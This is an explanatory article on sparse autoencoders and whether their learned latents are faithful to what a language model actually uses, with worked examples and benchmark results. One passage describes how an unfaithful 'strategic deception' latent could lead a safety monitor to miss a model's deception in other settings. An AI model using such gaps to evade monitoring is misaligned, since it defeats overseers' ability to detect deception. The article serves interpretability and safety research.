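# Faithful and merely predictive features in sparse autoencoders and other learned dictionaries

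## How a learned dictionary describes a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list called a dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and people can often name the concept it matches, such as "French text" or "program code". SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. Safety researchers hope to use them to detect behavior such as deception from a model's internal state. However, a dictionary entry can closely track a concept and help describe the model's state even when the model doesn't use that entry.

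### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers work on the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of a single component, often a layer's MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately.

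Interpreting an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

A better candidate is a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in the vector. A dot product measures how much of the pattern a given activation contains. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in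 their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. There are apparent exceptions. For example, some models seem to arrange the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures.

### Superposition

In superposition, a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, with some overlap between the features. If concepts are directions, this is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

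*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two features. Each is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, which is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the first feature from h and the second from −h. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is zero, just as it is when both are off. At p = 1%, that happens about once in ten thousand tokens, and the readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout never explains more than half, however rare the features are. The network can therefore store two features in one number because the features are sparse and a nonlinear readout removes the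 interference between them.

Networks can learn such arrangements on their own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

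Superposition in large language models is less settled than the toy results may suggest. It would produce polysemantic neurons, but these also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, and they add that dictionary methods can return interpretable entries even where it is absent.

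### The autoencoder, step by step

Suppose the hypothesis is right and an activation x is a sparse sum of many directions. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them from a large sample of activations. It has more latents (learned units) than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues mainly used 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and their largest dictionary had 131,072.

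The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity, in the original design a ReLU:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The result z holds one number per latent, and most of these should be zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its value in z, together with a constant offset:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

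Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. What the sum misses, x − x̂, is the error term. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimize a loss, averaged over the sample:

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first part is the squared length of the error term. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes them toward zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Raising λ makes fewer latents fire but worsens the reconstruction. Trainers usually hold the decoder directions at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every value in z tiny and every decoder direction correspondingly long.

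Bricken and colleagues passed over stronger algorithms for this kind of problem, partly because those algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access from its activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, which is close to what the model's own MLP layers can compute. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues point out that it has yet to be tested empirically.

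This example applies the whole procedure to an activation of three numbers, x = (1.28, 1.54, 1.00), using an invented dictionary of four latents. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every latent has a bias of −0.2, and the decoder has no offset. In real SAEs, the encoder and decoder directions often start out the same and then diverge during training.

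| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −1.57 | −1.77 | 0 |

Two latents fire, and the decoder computes 1.80 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.80 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.08, 1.44, 0.80). This leaves an error term of (0.20, 0.10, 0.20), whose squared length is 0.09. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.80 + 0.80) = 0.26, so this token contributes 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35 to the loss.

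Papers often report two summary numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, here 2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations across a whole sample that the reconstruction captures.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The example also shows a flaw in the original method. The bias that reduced B's weak response to zero also subtracted 0.2 from A and C, so both came out too small. The L1 penalty adds to this shrinkage because it grows with the size of each value as well as the number of latents in use, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking every value. Later designs separate the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire.

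TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. With k = 2 and no bias, the example gives A = 2.00 and C = 1.00, and the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, regardless of the token's complexity. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead, keeping the largest values across many tokens, so a complex token can use more latents than a simple one.

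JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it by directly penalizing L0, the number of nonzero latents. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no gradient for training to follow, so they estimated one from values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

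These designs change how well an SAE trades reconstruction against sparsity. The two goals stay the same.

### Latents, features and labels

Early papers used the word "feature" both for the SAE's learned units and for whatever the language model represents. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) separated the two meanings in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A latent is a unit of the dictionary, with an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds when it does. A feature is a variable that the model itself represents. The claim that a given latent stands for a feature is a hypothesis about the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained over 30 million latents but noted that many of them probably overlap, so that number is not a count of the features in Gemma. Some latents in a large dictionary never fire. Nobody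 has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned toward defining it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

Training does not name a dictionary's latents, so they have to be interpreted afterward. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, and look for what they share. A person or another language model can do this, and automated pipelines then score the result. A second method finds the output words that the latent's decoder direction favors most. The two methods agree in one of the survey's examples, where the latent fires on a passage about cooking starch and its direction favors "food", "Foods" and "consumer".

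### Probes, ablation and steering

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with a concept the researcher has chosen. The researcher labels a set of texts for that concept and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. If the probe works, the activation contains the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues observe that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights.

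To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Ablation sets a latent to zero, or to its average value, and lets the rest of the model run. In the worked example, setting A to zero subtracts 1.80 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves an activation of (0.20, 0.10, 1.00). Researchers can also ablate neurons. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, ablating a neuron that detected French text raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

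Steering instead adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation, whether or not the latent was active. In the example, adding D three times gives (−0.52, 1.54, −1.40). Researchers have also steered with directions found by other methods, including one that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering does not mean the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

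### What the training objective leaves out

The loss includes terms for error and sparsity, but none for what the language model does after the activation. Suppose that latent A fires only on French text, and that every later layer of the model depends only on the third number in the activation. A's direction has a zero there, so the model cannot be using it. The loss on the example is still 0.35, so training would keep A. The passages that activate A most strongly would also give it a clean label, even though ablating it would not change the model's output.

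Training a dictionary to minimize squared error favors directions that vary a lot across the sample, whether or not they matter much to the model's output. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Braun and colleagues, who trained one SAE in the ordinary way and another to preserve the model's output and later activations. The ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while the other had two. When Braun and colleagues replaced the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, the output barely changed.

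A transcoder, a dictionary that predicts a component's output from its input, has a similar pair of terms in its loss. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their own training made "no use of the downstream effects" of a direction to find it. They saw this as an advantage because effects not used in training can later serve as an independent check on the learned latents.

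## What it means for a feature to be faithful

A latent is faithful when it stands for a variable that the original model uses in its computation. Most evidence about latents concerns other things, such as the activations, the text on which a latent fires, or the behavior of an edited model. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from "features of the model", which the model's computations use. A dictionary can find features of the activations while missing features of the model.

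### Five claims about a latent

The reconstruction claim is that a latent helps describe the activations. It is true if, at the same sparsity, the dictionary reconstructs the activations less accurately without that latent. This depends only on the activations, so it doesn't show how later layers use them or whether the latent matches a nameable concept.

The prediction claim is that a latent's firing correlates with a concept or behavior. It is true if the latent's firing helps predict whether the concept or behavior is present in texts that weren't used to choose the latent. The latent may still contribute very little to reconstruction, and editing it may have no effect, because the correlation can come from the texts rather than from anything the model computes.

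The editing claim is that changing a latent's value changes the output in a specified way. It is true if the edit has that effect and a random edit of the same size doesn't. A successful edit doesn't show that the unedited model uses the latent's variable, because the edit can work through a pathway that is normally inactive, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrated. A latent can also be good at steering the output toward a concept but poor at detecting that concept.

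The use claim is that the latent stands for a variable that the unedited model uses, which is what it means for the latent to be faithful. This requires that the latent's value follow the variable and that later parts of the model compute with the variable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar pair of criteria from the philosopher Harding, that the activations carry information about a property and that the system uses that information to perform a task.

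*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science define representation, and it counts internal and delayed effects as use. For example, a system may hold a fact in working memory and never need to act on it. A latent can therefore be faithful even if ablating it leaves the next token unchanged. A faithful latent can also account for very little of the variance.

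An example from the Apollo post separates the claim that a model uses a feature from the weaker claims. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE tends to learn one latent for each of the four combinations, because then only one latent fires per object instead of two. The "blue square" latent helps reconstruction and detects blue squares perfectly. Ablating it would change the output, since its direction includes both color and shape, but no later layer reads "blue square" as a single variable.

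The label claim is that the latent's label correctly names the variable the model uses. This claim is true if the label fits even on inputs where that variable and similar ones differ. It implies the use claim, because the model must use a variable for the label to name, but a latent can be faithful and have the wrong label. The *Case Study* of SAE features on the Mechanistic Validity website points out that the usual evidence for labels is circular, because the same passages are used to choose a label and to support it. A latent labeled "deception" might equally respond to long sentences, or to formal language combined with negation.

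### A good predictor that the model ignores

In an invented model, the activation has two perpendicular directions, u and v. The coefficient on each is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Direction u is on for 10% of tokens, and v matches u on 95% of the tokens where u is on and 95% of those where u is off. The model's output is twice the coefficient on u, so v does not affect it.

Suppose one latent fires exactly when v is on. In 1,000 tokens, u is on for 100, and v is on for 95 of those and for 45 (5%) of the other 900. The latent therefore fires on 140 tokens, 95 of which have u on. As a detector of u, it has 95% accuracy, 95% recall (the share of u's appearances that it detects) and 68% precision (the share of its firings that are correct). Ablating it doesn't change the output, whereas ablating an active latent for u changes the output by 2.

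If a dictionary had room for only one of u and v, training it to reconstruct its input would produce a latent for v, the wrong one, simply because v varies more. The variance of an on-off variable is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time it is on. This gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 for u and 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.120 for v, a total of 0.210. A dictionary that holds only v, and leaves u at its mean, explains 0.120/0.210 = 57% of the variance, while one that holds only u explains 43%.

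Suppose the inputs change so that v is still on 14% of the time, but independently of u. The v latent then fires on only 14% of the inputs where u is on, and u is on in only 10% of the inputs where the latent fires, which is no better than chance. The latent's accuracy as a detector of u falls to 79%, below the 90% that a detector would get by never firing. Its explained variance stays at 57%, so this failure would not show up in the reconstruction score.

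| | Latent for u | Latent for v |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained on its own | 43% | 57% |
| Recall and precision for u, original inputs | 100%, 100% | 95%, 68% |
| Recall and precision for u, u and v independent | 100%, 100% | 14%, 10% |
| Change in output when ablated while active | 2 | 0 |

Ablation gives the right result here because the latent's decoder direction is exactly v. Ordinary training would tilt that direction toward u. Since u and v are correlated on the original inputs, a latent that fires with v reconstructs better if its direction includes about 0.67 parts of u to each part of v. It then explains 83% of the variance, compared with 77% for a latent that fires with u and has its own best direction. Ablating the tilted latent changes the output by about 1.35, because the subtraction removes part of u. The latent would therefore pass a simple ablation test, even though it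 still fires with a variable that the model ignores.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* describes how an unfaithful latent could mislead a safety monitor. In its hypothetical case, researchers train an SAE on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and find a latent for "strategic deception". The model's deception comes from a broader "power dynamics" feature, not a dedicated deception feature, and the deceptive moments in those two games happen to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that the broader feature produces in other settings.

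Variance can be misleading in trained networks too. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a list of binary inputs, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet in the layer just before the outputs, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). A dictionary that has to limit its use of latents could drop the hard property with little increase in reconstruction error, even though half of the network's task depends on it.

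### Four outcomes in a 2026 survey

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and separates four outcomes. These outcomes overlap with the five claims but divide the subject differently, partly because they apply to whole methods and explanations as well as to single latents.

Recoverability is whether a method recovers a target structure that researchers have specified. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it, because quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations well. Researchers can measure it directly in synthetic data, where they know the true dictionary, but not in an ordinary language model. The result depends on the choice of target. In the invented model, a latent for v is a success if the target is the directions that make up the activations, but a failure if the target is the variables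 that the model reads.

A feature is semantically interpretable if a description of it makes predictions, about when the feature is active or what it affects, that distinguish it from alternatives. "Fires when v is on" is an excellent description by this standard, so semantic interpretability is weaker than the label claim, which also requires the model to use v.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it identifies computations that the original model uses. This definition is the closest match to the use claim, but it also covers the connections between features, so it applies to transcoders, which model a computation.

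Behavioral utility is success at a stated task, taking competing goals into account. A latent can be useful because it predicts something or because editing it has a desired effect, and neither requires the latent to be faithful. Utility also changes with the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two systems that alter information about a text's language. One removes it from text embeddings so that searches match meaning across languages, while the other strengthens it to control the language of a model's answers.

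### Redundant, rare and unread variables

A variable is redundant when the model carries it in several places, any one of which is enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The same can happen with latents. Suppose w is an exact copy of u, and the model's output is twice the larger of the two. Ablating either one alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both changes it by 2. Both latents are faithful under the use claim, since the model reads both.

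Ablating w alone gives the same result as ablating the ignored direction v alone, but a joint ablation can distinguish them. In the model that reads only u, ablating u and v together has the same effect as ablating u alone. Mueller also recommends forcing a component on when it would normally be off, which would reveal the effect of w, whereas turning on v would do nothing. It is uncertain how often strict redundancy occurs. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel causes often add together, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

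*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating a single unit that separates function words from content words in a trained network barely changed the prediction loss (by less than 0.001 nats). The paper explains that training had spread the feature over many units, and it recommends ablating the feature's direction, which removes the feature from all of them at once. On this view, one unit's firing is evidence that a feature the network uses is active, but not that this unit determined the next token.

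A variable can also matter only in rare contexts. If a model uses it on one token in 10,000, and ablating it there changes the output by 2, the average change over all tokens is 0.0002. That average would look like zero in most experiments, even though the model depends on the variable for those rare tokens.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured context-bound use with SAE latents in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete a sentence in which one named person gives something to another, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. The paper examined ten latents, each of which fired mainly when one particular name was the answer. On prompts where a latent's name was correct, ablating that latent reduced the name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits (the model's raw scores). Ablating it had almost no effect on the other prompts. The latents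 contribute to the answer but are partly redundant, since the model still got 98% of prompts right after fifteen such latents were ablated at once.

The remaining hard case is a variable that the model represents but never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) constructs a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but the zero weight shows that this unit has no effect on the output, so a latent for it would be predictive but unfaithful. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that trained networks can also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

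Showing that a trained transformer does not use a variable is much harder. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure, but ablating the directions for either had little effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection.

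In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where attention goes. The models therefore use these directions, although the ablations show that they can work without them.

Whether a feature is faithful can also depend on the layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, represents its user's expertise. A probe at layer 8 picked the correct level of expertise out of four 79% of the time. They then took the difference between activations for two of the levels and added it at various layers. Adding it at layer 8 produced about 1% of the full change in the output of a probe at the last layer, while adding it at layer 40 or later produced over 90%.

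That final probe gives weak evidence because expertise is hard to read from the later layers. The effect on the output is more direct evidence. Late edits changed about one in three of the model's five most probable next tokens, while edits at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, but it suggests that a latent could detect expertise well at a layer where the model doesn't yet use it.

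### Degrees of faithfulness and the choice of inputs

Both parts of the use claim can hold to a degree. A latent may track its variable closely but miss weak instances or fire on a few unrelated inputs. The model may also rely on the variable for only part of its answer, as with the name latents in GPT-2. The variable may itself be an approximation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties what an internal state represents to its role in a simplified causal model of the system, and considers a neural network that such a model fits closely but imperfectly. Calling a latent faithful then means that treating it as the variable predicts the network's behavior well, with some exceptions.

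It is hard to measure how much a model uses a variable. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which a model's internal state contains the right answer but the output doesn't reflect it. The paper divides the information about the answer in the output by the information about it in the internal state, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1. This works for the paper's purpose, but it would be misleading as a general measure of use, because it depends on correlation and a measure of use has to involve interventions. For example, on the original inputs, the activation carries 0.58 bits of information about the direction v. The output carries 0.30 bits, but only because it follows u, which is correlated with v. The ratio is therefore 0.51, even though the model never reads v.

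Faithfulness also depends on the inputs. Suppose a model's output is 2u on English text and 2v on program code. A latent for v is then unfaithful on English and faithful on code, and an average over both would hide the difference. Harding's criteria reflect this by defining representation relative to a task. According to the Apollo post, training SAEs on different datasets also produces very different sets of latents.

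The forum post on "strategic deception" argues for a stricter standard, under which a feature should be a property of the model's weights. It proposes testing whether someone could tell five real SAE features from five made-up ones with similar properties without relying on the dataset. The two views are compatible. The weights determine what a model would do on every possible input, including whether it switches from u to v when the text changes to code, but an experiment covers only some of those inputs. If a latent passes on English text, the result shows that it is faithful on English text, and it still has to be tested on code.

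## What reconstruction and benchmark scores can certify

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, and researchers rarely test each one for faithfulness. Papers instead report scores, usually for the whole dictionary or a sample of its latents. These scores help researchers compare training methods. They are weaker evidence that the latents represent variables the model uses, because some dictionaries with random parts also score well, as do dictionaries trained on language models with random weights.

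### Three measures of reconstruction

Mean squared error is the average squared length of the error term, E[‖x − x̂‖²]. Activations differ in scale between layers and models, so papers often convert this error into explained variance:

1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − E[x]‖²]

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation for every token. A dictionary with the same error as this guess scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one with a larger error than the guess scores below 0.

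Neither measure involves the rest of the language model, so researchers also substitute x̂ for x, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's loss rises. This loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of 0.1 nats means this probability fell by about 10% on a typical token.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, rescale the rise into a score known as loss recovered:

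(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing an activation can raise the loss so much that most reconstructions look good by comparison. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.35 and 10 nats, the dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, yet the model gives the correct token about 30% less probability.

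The rise in loss can reveal a mistake that explained variance misses. In the invented model whose output depends only on u, a dictionary that holds only v explains more variance than one that holds only u. But the dictionary with only v would make the output the same for every token, which any sensible loss would show. However, because the loss is an average over tokens, it can miss a feature that matters only rarely. It also measures the combined effect of all the latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly without giving any insight into the model.

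### A certificate for the whole dictionary

A loss measured on one sample of text may not hold on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, a paper from June 2026, derive a bound that does extend to new text from the same source:

R(M) ≤ R(h_G) + ε_loss + Δη

R(M) is the expected loss of the original model M on new text, in bits per token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep this loss within a fixed range by first averaging the model's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The range has width Δ, which is about 17 bits for Meta's Llama-3-8B.

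The pool G contains every latent that fires on a separate calibration sample of 2.24 million tokens. The stand-in h_G is the original model running on a reconstruction that uses only latents from G, and R(h_G) is its expected loss.

ε_loss is the average absolute difference between the model's normal loss and its loss when it runs on the dictionary's full reconstruction. η is the probability that a new piece of text needs a latent outside G.

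The proof has two steps. First, the model's normal loss on any text exceeds its loss on the full reconstruction by at most the absolute difference between the two, so the average excess over texts is at most ε_loss. Second, the full reconstruction and the one restricted to G are identical unless the full one uses a latent outside G. This happens with probability η and changes the loss by at most Δ, so the average change is at most Δη.

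All the terms on the right have to be estimated from N samples, so the full theorem adds margins for sampling error, which shrink in proportion to 1/√N. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, a total of 7.17. With 10,000 samples, the margins raise the bound to 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below the 16.97-bit loss from guessing uniformly. The bounds for layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 can be informative with enough data. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the three terms alone exceed 16.97 bits, so more data would not help. This may be partly because the experiment applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, regardless of how it was trained.

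Passing is a low standard. The damage from reconstruction enters the bound twice, once through R(h_G) and once as ε_loss. Llama's own loss is 5.29 bits, so when η is near zero, a dictionary can add about 5.8 bits per token and still pass. Layer 20 gets an informative certificate even though its reconstruction raises the loss to 8.73 bits and the model's top prediction matches the original one on only 36% of tokens.

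Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use "faithfulness" to describe only the model's predictive behavior through the whole dictionary, not the meaning or causal role of individual features. The inequality has no term for a single latent. The "blue square" dictionary, for example, has unfaithful latents but reconstructs the activations perfectly, so ε_loss is zero and the certificate is as tight as this method allows.

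In a further experiment, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested whether it matters which latent carries which value. They reassigned the latents' values using one fixed random permutation, which kept the values and their sparsity but attached them to the wrong directions. The loss gap grew substantially in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which shows that the learned directions matter for reconstruction. But as they note, an uninterpretable dictionary could be just as sensitive to shuffling.

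### Training a dictionary on the model's outputs

If matching activations is the wrong goal, researchers can train the dictionary to preserve the model's output instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, passed the reconstruction through the rest of the model during training, keeping the model's weights fixed. Their end-to-end SAEs minimize

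KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y is the original model's distribution over next tokens, ŷ is its distribution with the reconstruction, and the KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. The second part is the usual sparsity penalty, with weight φ. A variant adds the squared errors in the activations of all later layers.

Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, chosen because they raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

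| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to have the same effect on the output. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents therefore describe structure that the output hardly depends on.

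However, a reconstruction could preserve the output without preserving the computation, by using a later layer in a way the original model never does. The results show some sign of this, as the plain end-to-end SAE gave much larger errors in later activations than the ordinary one. It also learned quite different latents when trained from a different random seed. Adding the later activations to the objective removed most of both problems but slightly reduced sparsity. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

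This kind of training would fix the invented example with u and v, since a dictionary limited to one latent would learn u. But it would not fix the "blue square" dictionary, which preserves the output and is still the sparser option.

A lower loss may also come from a small correction to the whole dictionary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added an output term only for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20–50%, about as much as full end-to-end training. Small trainable adapters gave part or most of the same gain, and even an adapter that could change the SAE in only two independent ways gave more than half. Combining the methods added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share a common error that is easy to correct. If so, correcting it could account for much of the improvement in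 loss, with little change in what each latent represents.

### Known features that dictionaries miss

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features if they build the activations themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the synthetic data. They then compared each true direction with the nearest decoder direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

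In one setting where every feature was equally likely to be active, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained roughly 67% of the variance. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so the smallest has to reconstruct activations on its own.) In the BatchTopK dictionary, only three of the 3,200 features had a match with a similarity above 0.8.

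In a more realistic setting, feature frequencies had a heavy tail, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The firing frequencies largely explain how a dictionary can miss so much and still score 0.71. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, while the rarer half account for about 0.7%. Each feature adds to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it fires, so a dictionary could miss that rarer half and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. A feature for a rare behavior such as deception could easily be in that half.

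The artificial data differ from a language model's activations in some ways. The features fire independently of one another, and they are more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, compared with 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions in the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B. Crowding alone doesn't explain the failures, since TopK succeeded when the frequencies were equal. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the most, while the other designs did poorly despite explaining 77–89% of the variance.

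### What the SAEBench tests measure

Reconstruction scores don't show what individual latents track, so researchers combine them with other tests. SAEBench has eight metrics, including loss recovered, a measure of feature absorption and a test of how well knowledge can be removed from a model. Researchers often cite five others when arguing about whether latents are real.

Sparse probing trains a linear probe on a few latents instead of the whole activation. It uses the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept well.

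Automated interpretability tests a description that a language model wrote for a latent. A language model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The procedure encodes both "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and decodes the result back into the model. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others. Because the procedure searches for latents that make the edit work, a dictionary can score well even if the best latents weren't obvious in advance.

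Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. For example, if its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, the classifier can identify profession from gender. The test ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains on balanced data.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as four professions. It then ablates the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the others lose on average. A high score means that different latents carry information about different classes.

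RAVEL is the only one of these five tests that runs the language model on an edited activation. Sparse probing and automated interpretability measure when latents fire, so they provide evidence about the prediction claim. SCR and TPP involve ablation, but they measure its effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, which might use information that the language model does not use. RAVEL supports the editing claim, but none of the five tests establishes the use claim.

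Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found that those with better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on the other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction but had the best results on five of the eight metrics.

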